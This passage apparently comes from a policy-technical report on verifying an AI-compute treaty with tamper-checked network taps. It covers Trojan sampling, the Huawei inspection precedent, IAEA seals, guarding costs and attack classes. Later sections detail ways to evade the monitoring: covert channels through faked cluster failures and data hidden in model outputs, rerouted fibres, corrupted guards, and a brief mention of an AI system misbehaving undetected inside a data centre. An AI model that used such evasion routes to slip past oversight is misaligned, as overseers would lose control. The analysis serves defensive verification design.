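| 10 | 95% | 74% | 0% |
| 5 | 77% | 49% | 0% |
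| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

A laboratory may miss an altered cell at random, for instance because dust covers it. Each further altered chip in the sample then gives the laboratory another chance to find the change. Destroying more chips does not help against the changes covered by the last column, such as swapping cells that look alike under the microscope. A state can rehearse on the same type of microscope and choose a change of this kind.

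A 25% chance of discovery deters a covert adversary if it would lose more than four times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain. At 12.5%, the loss has to be more than eight times the gain. Unless a second chip watches the same link, a dishonest prover has good reason to tamper with only one chip, because one unmonitored link may be enough to get its results out.

Destroying 50 FPGAs costs $250,000, but the time needed to inspect them may be a bigger problem. At the speed of the microscope trial in Bochum, one microscope would take about five months to cover a die of 100 square millimetres, and about 21 years to cover 50 such dies. Even 20 microscopes would need about a year, and Cankaya wants a system that states can deploy in weeks or months. The parties could put the other 150 chips into service while the laboratories work, since a late discovery would still expose the attacker. They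 could also start with the fixed parts of each FPGA, such as the data receivers, where a Trojan added at the factory would be most useful to an attacker.

The laboratory can find a few altered chips by comparing the chips with one another, without the maker's secret layout. But as Flashbots points out, this comparison won't reveal a Trojan that all of the chips contain.

### Who believes the laboratory?

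The workshop did not finish a protocol. One problem it left open is how to prove a finding after the chip has been taken apart, because a laboratory could report a Trojan that never existed. One option in the notes is to stop the dissection halfway and keep the rest of the chip as evidence, but the built-in key cannot be used to identify a chip that no longer works. Another suggestion is to do the analysis in public, as officials do when they recount votes.

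Rival states could put staff from both sides at the microscope and give each side every image as it appears. They might still prefer to work separately, since the prover is looking for leaks and the verifier for false records. If each side takes 25 of the 50 chips home and trusts only its own results, its chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips falls from 95% to 75%. Ordering 50 more chips would let each side examine 50, raising that chance to about 90% for another $250,000.

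Another danger is that the laboratory is careless. The workshop proposes mixing some deliberately altered chips into the batch, committing beforehand to a list that identifies them, and revealing the list after the tests. The manufacturer would have to make these chips, which would give it practice at the tampering the parties fear. If the laboratory works from a layout, the parties can alter the layout file instead, as the Bochum team did.

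### Loading the circuit and making the key

Each side uses its own computers to translate the agreed design into a configuration file for the FPGA. If the two files have the same hash, staff from both sides watch somebody load the file and lock the chip. Comparing the hashes catches tampering on one side's computers. But both sides would probably use software from the chip's maker, and a malicious change in that software would give them the same bad file.

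The signing key needs separate protection, because destroying a sample cannot show whether somebody has copied a key. Chip companies often create the key outside the chip and then write it to the chip, but Flashbots rejects this method because whoever creates the key can keep a copy. It prefers a random-number generator on the chip, combined with a circuit that derives a second key from tiny accidental differences in the silicon. The parties can have the generator make its key after the tap is installed, so that people who handled the chip earlier had no key to copy, although they could still have tampered with the generator.

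### What Britain learned from inspecting Huawei

Britain struggled for years to compare files with their source. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telecoms networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over what they examined. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and had produced 30 reports that year. Auditors checked annually that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

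The HCSEC Oversight Board included officials, telecoms companies and Huawei itself. In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2018) offered only "limited assurance", partly because the software running in British networks might differ from the software the centre had examined. Commsrisk, a website about telecoms risk, quotes the board's remedy, which was for Huawei to make its builds repeatable so that the centre could compile the source code itself and compare the result with the installed program.

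In 2019 the board again gave only limited assurance and reported further serious engineering problems, though it did not blame Chinese state interference, as Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) recorded limited progress on the earlier problems. During 2020 Huawei finally supplied source code that matched the shipped product for eight builds, and it promised to do the same for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain from that December. It also fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering over the year.

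The board thus gave "limited assurance" because of careless engineering, not because anyone had found a backdoor. Careless engineering is still a security risk, because attackers can exploit accidental flaws as well as planted ones, and a supplier can pass off a planted flaw as an accident.

A tap should be much easier to check than Huawei's products. The centre had to follow a wide range of changing software, whereas the parties to a treaty would compare one file for a small circuit that stays the same for years. Delays in delivering and replacing equipment would still be a problem. Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested in 2020, although the board found that this did no harm. In 2018 the board called long-term reliance on an outdated operating system unacceptable, but at the end of 2020 a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed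 attention.

US export rules limited the centre's usefulness more abruptly. The United States tightened them in May 2020, which affected the parts Huawei could use. The NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products, and in July it advised British operators to stop buying them. The government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. If sanctions forced a supplier to change its chips, a treaty's inspectors could likewise lose years of work, which is another reason to buy the whole stock early.

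### Installing and guarding the taps

Once the taps reach the data centre under guard, the parties have to decide whose staff may install them. The United States and the Soviet Union settled a similar question in 1990, when they agreed on ways to measure each other's underground nuclear tests. For one method, the visitors installed their own sensors and cables while the host's staff watched, and only the visitors' cables could run in the cableways set aside for them. The visitors could bring their own power source or use the host's electricity through converters, which the visitors normally supplied. At least ten days before installing the first sensors, they had to describe the computer program and recording format they would use. These rules cover electrical power in more detail than the tap proposals do.

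*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that, while the devices are in service, the parties should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does, and not expect to make tampering impossible. The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its traditional metal seal has distinctive marks inside, which the agency photographs before use. Inspectors later cut off the seal and send it to headquarters in Vienna for comparison. Another type closes around a bundle of optical fibres and cuts some of them in a random pattern, which inspectors can photograph and check on the spot. The agency's surveillance cameras sit in sealed housings and sign their pictures, so a substituted picture would fail the signature check.

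A state under inspection may suspect the inspectors' cameras. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in Iran destroyed one of the International Atomic Energy Agency's four cameras there. Iran removed the cameras and said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used them. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called that idea absurd. Iran agreed to new cameras only in December, after the workshop had gone unwatched for about half a year. The deal also let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera with inspectors present.

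A gap like this would be worse for a network tap. If a seal breaks on a container of uranium, inspectors can measure the uranium again, but nobody can recover unrecorded traffic from a fibre. A broken seal on a tap shows only that something happened since the last visit, so the parties also need cameras or guards to show when it happened, and a second tap to cover the gap.

Guards would soon cost more than the hardware. If each side kept one person beside the taps around the clock, each post would need about five full-time staff to cover the 168-hour week, allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $150,000 per person, the ten staff would cost $1.5 million a year, compared with a one-time cost of $885,000 for the parts. Cankaya's cost figures don't include physical security.

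### Removing, replacing and scrapping taps

The parties can keep testing after installation by pulling out taps without warning. If they remove 15 of the 150 each year at random, a single altered tap stays in service for five years with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

so they have a 41% chance of catching it, again assuming that the laboratory recognises it. They would need 75 replacements over the five years. An order of 300 chips would provide these, even after 75 had gone to the first test, and would cost $1.5 million.

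These removals put the prover's confidential data at risk, because the chip has handled it. The data should disappear when the chip loses power, but a malicious chip might have enough hidden storage for an encryption key. The prover will therefore want the laboratory on its own premises, with staff from both sides. Splitters can go to any laboratory, since they store nothing.

Repairs need equally strict rules, since American intelligence made much use of maintenance visits in Iraq. The simplest rule is that nobody repairs a tap on site. Staff replace it with a spare drawn at random from a sealed stock and send the failed tap to the laboratory. The draw is random because a prover could break an unaltered tap in the hope that an altered spare replaces it. Examining failed taps cannot replace the random removals, because the prover has some control over which taps fail.

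When a tap leaves service, the verifier cancels its key so that nobody can use it to sign new hashes, and both sides watch the chip being destroyed.

### What happens at larger scale

Taps inside the data centre need many more chips. For each unit of 256 AI chips, Cankaya estimates that they need three to six FPGAs for storage traffic and one for randomly sampled traffic between AI chips. The table applies these rates to a single site and to the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing power).

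| FPGAs needed for | Site of 200,000 GPUs | Parts cost at that site | World, 15 million H100-equivalents | World, 100 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-south traffic | 150 | $0.9 million | 11,250 | 75,000 |
| Storage traffic | 2,300–4,700 | $27–47 million | 176,000–352,000 | 1.17–2.35 million |
| Sampled traffic between AI chips | 780 | About $20 million | 58,600 | 390,600 |

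Cankaya's research note states an assumption of 15 million H100-equivalents, or 58,600 units, but mistakenly gives the storage total for 100 million, which is 1.17 to 2.35 million FPGAs. At three to six FPGAs per unit, 58,600 units need only 176,000 to 352,000. The total for all taps inside data centres falls in the same proportion, from between 1.6 and 2.7 million to between 234,000 and 410,000. That would be a noticeable share, but far less than half, of the few million larger FPGAs that the industry probably makes each year. Demand may still reach the higher figures soon, because the note also cites a forecast that the world's stock will reach 100 million H100-equivalents by 2027.

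Testing the devices is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. Even for storage taps, the parts come to only about 0.3–0.5% of the cost of the data centre. If the parties destroyed a quarter of the order in testing and still needed enough storage taps for one site, they would have to examine between 780 and 1,560 chips. At five months per chip, this would take one microscope 325 to 650 years. A smaller sample of about 60 chips would give a 95% chance of finding an alteration that affects one chip in twenty, however large the order, but it would almost certainly miss a single altered chip among thousands.

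Baker and colleagues also describe a finer-grained version, with a tap on every AI chip or at least every server. With eight chips to a server, the same site would need 25,000 taps at one per server, or 200,000 at one per chip. Nobody could guard each of those individually, so the parties would have to rely on seals and occasional checks.

The cost of guarding also depends on the number of sites, because a small site needs fewer taps than a large one but just as many guards. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so inspectors must cover small sites too. Guarding a hundred of them at $1.5 million each would cost $150 million a year.

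## How might a state actor still succeed?

Suppose both sides' chips check each other, guards watch the taps around the clock, and laboratories take apart a random sample of the hardware. A state can still look for one flaw that defeats several of these checks at once. It can target the glass, the building or the staff, which the chips do not check. It can also cause so many faults that nobody takes an alarm seriously.

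| Class of attack | Who might use it | Main defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness in several chips | Prover or third state | Different makers and tools, plus a second kind of evidence | Few suppliers and a single agreed specification |
| Substituted optical part | Prover or verifier | Microscopes, test light and surprise removals | Swaps between two checks |
| Access during construction, installation or repair | Mostly the prover | Escorts, sensors, jammers, and no traffic without a working tap | Hidden paths that predate the inspectors |
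| Compromised inspector or guard | Prover or verifier | Mixed teams and random rosters | Secrets small enough to memorise |
| Deliberate faults | Prover or third state | Fault limits and a third party's recorder | Anomalies that nobody can explain |

### One flaw in several chips

Cross-checking fails if the devices have the same vulnerabilities, so Cankaya wants them to share little code or architecture. To see how much depends on this, take a link with three hashing processors, each with a 10% chance of compromise. A false record goes unnoticed only if all three fail. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is

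0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that a tenth of each processor's risk, or one percentage point, comes from a cause common to all three, such as a backdoor in a design tool. In 1% of cases they all fail together. In the other 99%, each still fails separately with a probability of about 9.1%, which keeps its total risk at 10%. The chance that all three fail becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1%

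This is about eleven times as high, and adding processors hardly lowers it.

| Processors that must all fail | Independent risks | A tenth of the risk in common | Half of the risk in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The closed evaluation facility also has three computing clusters, but one of them belongs to the prover. A dishonest prover only has to corrupt the other two, so the verifier should use the first row of the table.

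A shared supplier is an obvious common cause. Two suppliers in the same country, such as AMD and Altera, can be nearly as bad, because one government could pressure both.

A flaw in the specification is harder to avoid, because the chips have to follow the same specification to produce identical hashes. If it doesn't cover some rare kind of packet, every correctly built chip will leave that packet out of its hash, and the hashes will still match. Buying different chips doesn't fix this, so both sides have to find the gap by reading and testing the specification.

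A second kind of evidence would help, such as the memory challenge Cankaya describes. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it under a time limit. A server that keeps an undeclared model in memory has no room for all the data and must fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two. But filling the memory of a whole unit takes tens of minutes, and Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could tell one server's memory from another's. Cankaya also suggests that modified taps could issue the challenges, but then a flaw in the taps might defeat both kinds of evidence.

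### An attacker who picks targets

The percentages above are calculated as if compromises happened by chance, but a state chooses what to attack. If it finds a way into one supplier, it will use what it has learned on the next, so separate supply chains do not make the risks independent. It will also attack wherever the defence is weakest, and move on when that defence improves. Nobody has the data to say whether the chance of compromise is 10% or 1%.

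An attacker can also wait until everything is in place. Suppose that 1,000 links each have a 0.1% chance that all their processors are corrupt. The chance that at least one such link exists is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A prover that can work out which link it is needs no other.

Rekhi and colleagues rank attackers without using probabilities, and let analysts build their own scales around what matters to them, such as how long an attack takes. For a tap, it may be more useful to count the fewest companies and people an attacker would have to control at the same time. To leave packets out of the record on a link with two hashing chips, a prover must control both chips or exploit a flaw they share. A guard who lets somebody reroute the fibre before it reaches either chip would also be enough. Adding a third chip makes it harder to compromise the chips, but no harder to reroute the fibre.

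To choose targets, an attacker also needs to know where the parts will go. A supply-chain expert told Krebs on Security (2018) that hiding a government buyer from the seller is a fairly standard technique, but also called it "an ongoing cat and mouse game".

### The glass and the building

The gateway design relies on both sides trusting the splitters, the one-way parts and the fibres. An attacker who cannot corrupt the chips may replace these optical parts instead. A fake splitter could contain electronics in its housing, or it could treat unusual wavelengths differently, so that a hidden signal misses the branch the other side monitors.

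Hidden electronics and altered glass in a splitter are both easier to find than a Trojan in a chip. Electronics need power, unlike a real splitter, and an inspector who opened the housing would see them. A splitter that diverts too much light leaves the other branches dimmer, which both sides can measure. Inspectors have to test the glass at more wavelengths than the link normally uses to catch any that it handles differently. An attacker's best chance is to swap a part after one check and swap it back before the next, but inspectors can make this risky by removing parts without notice.

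A genuine splitter does not help if the traffic takes another route. In some data centres, storage traffic and north-south traffic share switches, so data may leave by an unexpected path. Cankaya suggests placing several taps along a path to detect this, and notes that separate physical networks would make detection easier. The position of a wire is better evidence of a packet's route than the packet's header.

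The building itself is a bigger problem. A large part of the appeal of taps is that states could add them to existing data centres, but the prover will have had such a building to itself for years before inspectors arrive. It could have laid a hidden cable or installed equipment that signals over the power lines. Cankaya names the construction process as a possible target but does not work out a defence.

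MIRI proposes combining enclosures, sensors, jammers and unannounced hardware inspections, with parts costing less than 1% of the monitored cluster. In the system overview, Cankaya considers limiting covert signals to below a few kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them. Power-line filters could delay a quick rollout, because workers assemble and test the most secure types mostly by hand and in small numbers. Jamming does not work against a hidden optical fibre, so inspectors would have to find the fibre.

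Cankaya also lists secure installation as an open question. A fully loaded link of 100 gigabits per second carries 45 terabytes in an hour, or 45 copies of a one-terabyte model, so even a short gap in the record matters. The simplest rule is to keep a link off until both sides have checked its tap, and to turn it off again whenever the tap fails. A prover will dislike this rule because it loses revenue during every repair.

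### Inspectors and guards

A guard can look away while someone swaps a part, or carry a secret out of the building. A dishonest prover's own guards already help it, so the verifier depends entirely on the people it sends.

Suppose that the prover can recruit each of the five people who staff a post with a probability of 2%. The chance that it gets at least one at a given site is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

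With a hundred sites and 500 guards, a state actor is almost certain to succeed somewhere. The 2% is only an assumption, but a large programme should expect some of its staff to work for the other side. Putting two verifier guards on every shift, paired at random and at short notice, would make it much less likely that everyone present is corrupt, but it would double the verifier's wage bill.

The greatest danger to the prover's secrets is in the evaluation facility, where machines controlled by the verifier handle model weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. A 256-bit encryption key is only 64 hexadecimal characters, which a determined inspector could memorise. The facility may be as small as three server racks, so the parties can guard it much more strictly than the rest of the building. Sharing one facility among several data centres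 would create fewer places for leaks than building one in each, but confidential data would then have to leave the prover's building.

### Faults on purpose

Large AI clusters fail constantly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of GPU time. From this, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If a failure cuts off an answer that could have been 8,000 tokens long, the point where it stops can carry

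log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits

One faked failure could therefore report which of 8,000 secret experiments had worked best.

Ten faked failures a day would be hard to notice, because the daily number would already vary by about ten in either direction. Over a year, they would add 3,650 to an expected total of about 35,000, which normally varies by only about 190, so a verifier that knew the true failure rate would notice. But a prover that faked failures from the first day could make 106 a day look normal, so the verifier needs a baseline from a source the prover does not control. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the hashed records for suspicious failure rates. They also suggest that the active warden could add artificial failures, which would garble the hidden message but mean that some customers lose their answers.

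A state that wants to discredit the system can use faults too. Suppose that honest malfunctions cause 20 hash mismatches a year, that a cheating prover would cause two more, and that the verifier puts the chance that the prover is cheating at 10%. On average, cheating then accounts for 0.2 mismatches out of 20.2, or about 1%. A verifier that accused the prover after every mismatch would be wrong 99 times out of 100. If engineers could reduce honest malfunctions to one every five years, a mismatch would be as likely to come from cheating as from a malfunction. Reliable hardware therefore matters more for deterrence than it might seem, and a third state that adds faults makes any prover's cheating harder to distinguish from malfunctions.

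Any estimate of deterrence has to include the chance that others will accept the verifier's finding. Suppose a verifier has a 96% chance of noticing a violation, but only one in ten of the violations it notices leads to a finding that others accept. The cheater then faces a 9.6% chance of an accepted finding, so only a loss more than ten times the expected gain will deter it.

The parties could avoid some disputes about intent by agreeing that once a device exceeds its fault limit, its supplier must replace it and admit extra inspectors, whatever the cause. This would also give suppliers less reason to pass off sabotage as a malfunction. But an honest supplier would face the same consequences if a third state had caused the faults.

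### Does an attacker have to succeed every time?

Cankaya argues that secrecy puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because a covert state loses as soon as anyone catches it, while an openly hostile one can keep trying. The covert attacker has to get past every layer of defence at once, on every attempt, and its corrupted devices must keep producing believable records. The verifier can re-examine those records years later with better software, so the attacker also has to guess what future analysts will be able to find.

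Rehearsal weakens this argument, as Cankaya acknowledges. If practising on a replica lowers the risk of exposure from 1% to 0.01% per use, the risk over a hundred uses falls from 63% to about 1%. But a replica can only reproduce what the attacker knows, so it won't include the guards' rosters, the samples the verifier will pick or the placement of the circuit in each FPGA, as long as the verifier keeps these secret and changes them from time to time.

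Cankaya also assumes that the attackers use AI. A state could have AI agents search a copy of the tap for flaws around the clock, and keep the findings secret. The other side can run the same search, and a small fixed circuit has far fewer places for a flaw than the software in the evaluation facility. But a state with much better AI than the other still has an advantage in this search.

Cankaya published the system overview as a draft to attract criticism, and several readers doubted that detection would deter anyone. One pointed out that the verifier may rely on AI inspectors to judge what a model was used for, which would raise many false alarms. A cheating prover could use these false alarms to persuade the verifier to ignore all alarms. Another reader added that the cheater would not have to evade the random samples, because it could stay within the normal range of false alarms, and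 no investigation could establish more than the detector's error rate allowed. This reader could not think of an engineering solution.

The draft only partly answers this objection. It calls for a low rate of false alarms but does not specify how to investigate them. The objection is strong when the rules concern the purpose of a computation, which is a matter of judgement. It is weaker for the taps, because it is clear whether a hash matches, and only the cause of a mismatch is in doubt.

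A third reader asked about an AI system that misbehaves inside an honest prover's data centre, an attacker the threat model omits. The system's traffic would hash correctly, and the prospect of later punishment might not deter it.

### Would a state tamper with the taps at all?

A dishonest prover has several ways to cheat that leave every tap as its makers built it.

| Route | Rough capacity | Main defence |
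|---|---|---|
| Data hidden in model outputs | Up to 40 megabits per second from 200,000 GPUs | More exact re-running |
| Faked failures | About 1,000 bits per day | Screening and artificial failures |
| Radio signals that bypass the taps | About 1,000 bits per second over three metres in a laboratory | Jammers, enclosures and sensors |
| Undeclared data centre | Taps set no limit | Chip tracking, power and heat monitoring, intelligence work |
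| Altered tap | Potentially a large share of the link | Everything described so far |

Cankaya and colleagues get the figure for model outputs from the 0.1 bits per token that inexact re-running leaves open. At 2,000 tokens per second from each GPU, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 megabits per second

which would move a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is answering questions at full speed and the prover controls every answer.

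Further measures could greatly reduce the figure. If the prover records which requests its machines processed together and which software they used, the verifier can reproduce the rounding errors exactly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output, because better predictions leave less room for a hidden message.

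One reader of Cankaya's draft called exact re-running a nightmare, because a single unpredictable component in the software would spoil it. Developers would then have a reason to move their serious work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but said that training is much harder to repeat. Cankaya would start by checking how finished models are used, and rely on audits of newly trained models until training checks are ready.

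A prover could also run secret work on monitored machines without crossing the internal taps. Customers can type anything, so instructions can arrive in ordinary questions. Cankaya expects that a planned rack of 576 chips, joined by copper that splitters cannot tap, could train a model that counted as frontier in early 2026. The results would still have to pass the north-south taps, but the prover could send out a short one in a faked failure.

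A state could avoid the taps by using undeclared sites. A reader of the draft objected that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The reader said the parties therefore need at least a chip-tracking system they both trust. Cankaya agreed that the problem is very important but considers it more political than technical, and leaves it out of the design.

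A hidden site is hard to run. A hundred thousand H100 chips, less than 1% of the world's stock, would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared imaging can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, but that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. If the same chips were split among a hundred sites, each site would draw about 0.7 megawatts and be much easier to hide. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one of these projects exchanged data only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones.

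Altering a tap would rarely be a prover's first choice. It requires access to a rival's supply chain or equipment, and a discovered Trojan is harder to explain away than odd wording in a chatbot's answer. A verifier that wants secrets can instead hack the company or recruit its employees. Only a third state that wants to wreck the agreement might start with the hardware, because a few faults would be enough.

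The order could change as other defences improve. If re-running became exact and chip tracking left few places to hide a data centre, an altered tap would be one of the few remaining ways to get large results out. A Trojan has to be in the chip before the chip reaches the data centre, so a state that thinks it may need one later may have to plant it before it has decided whether to cheat.
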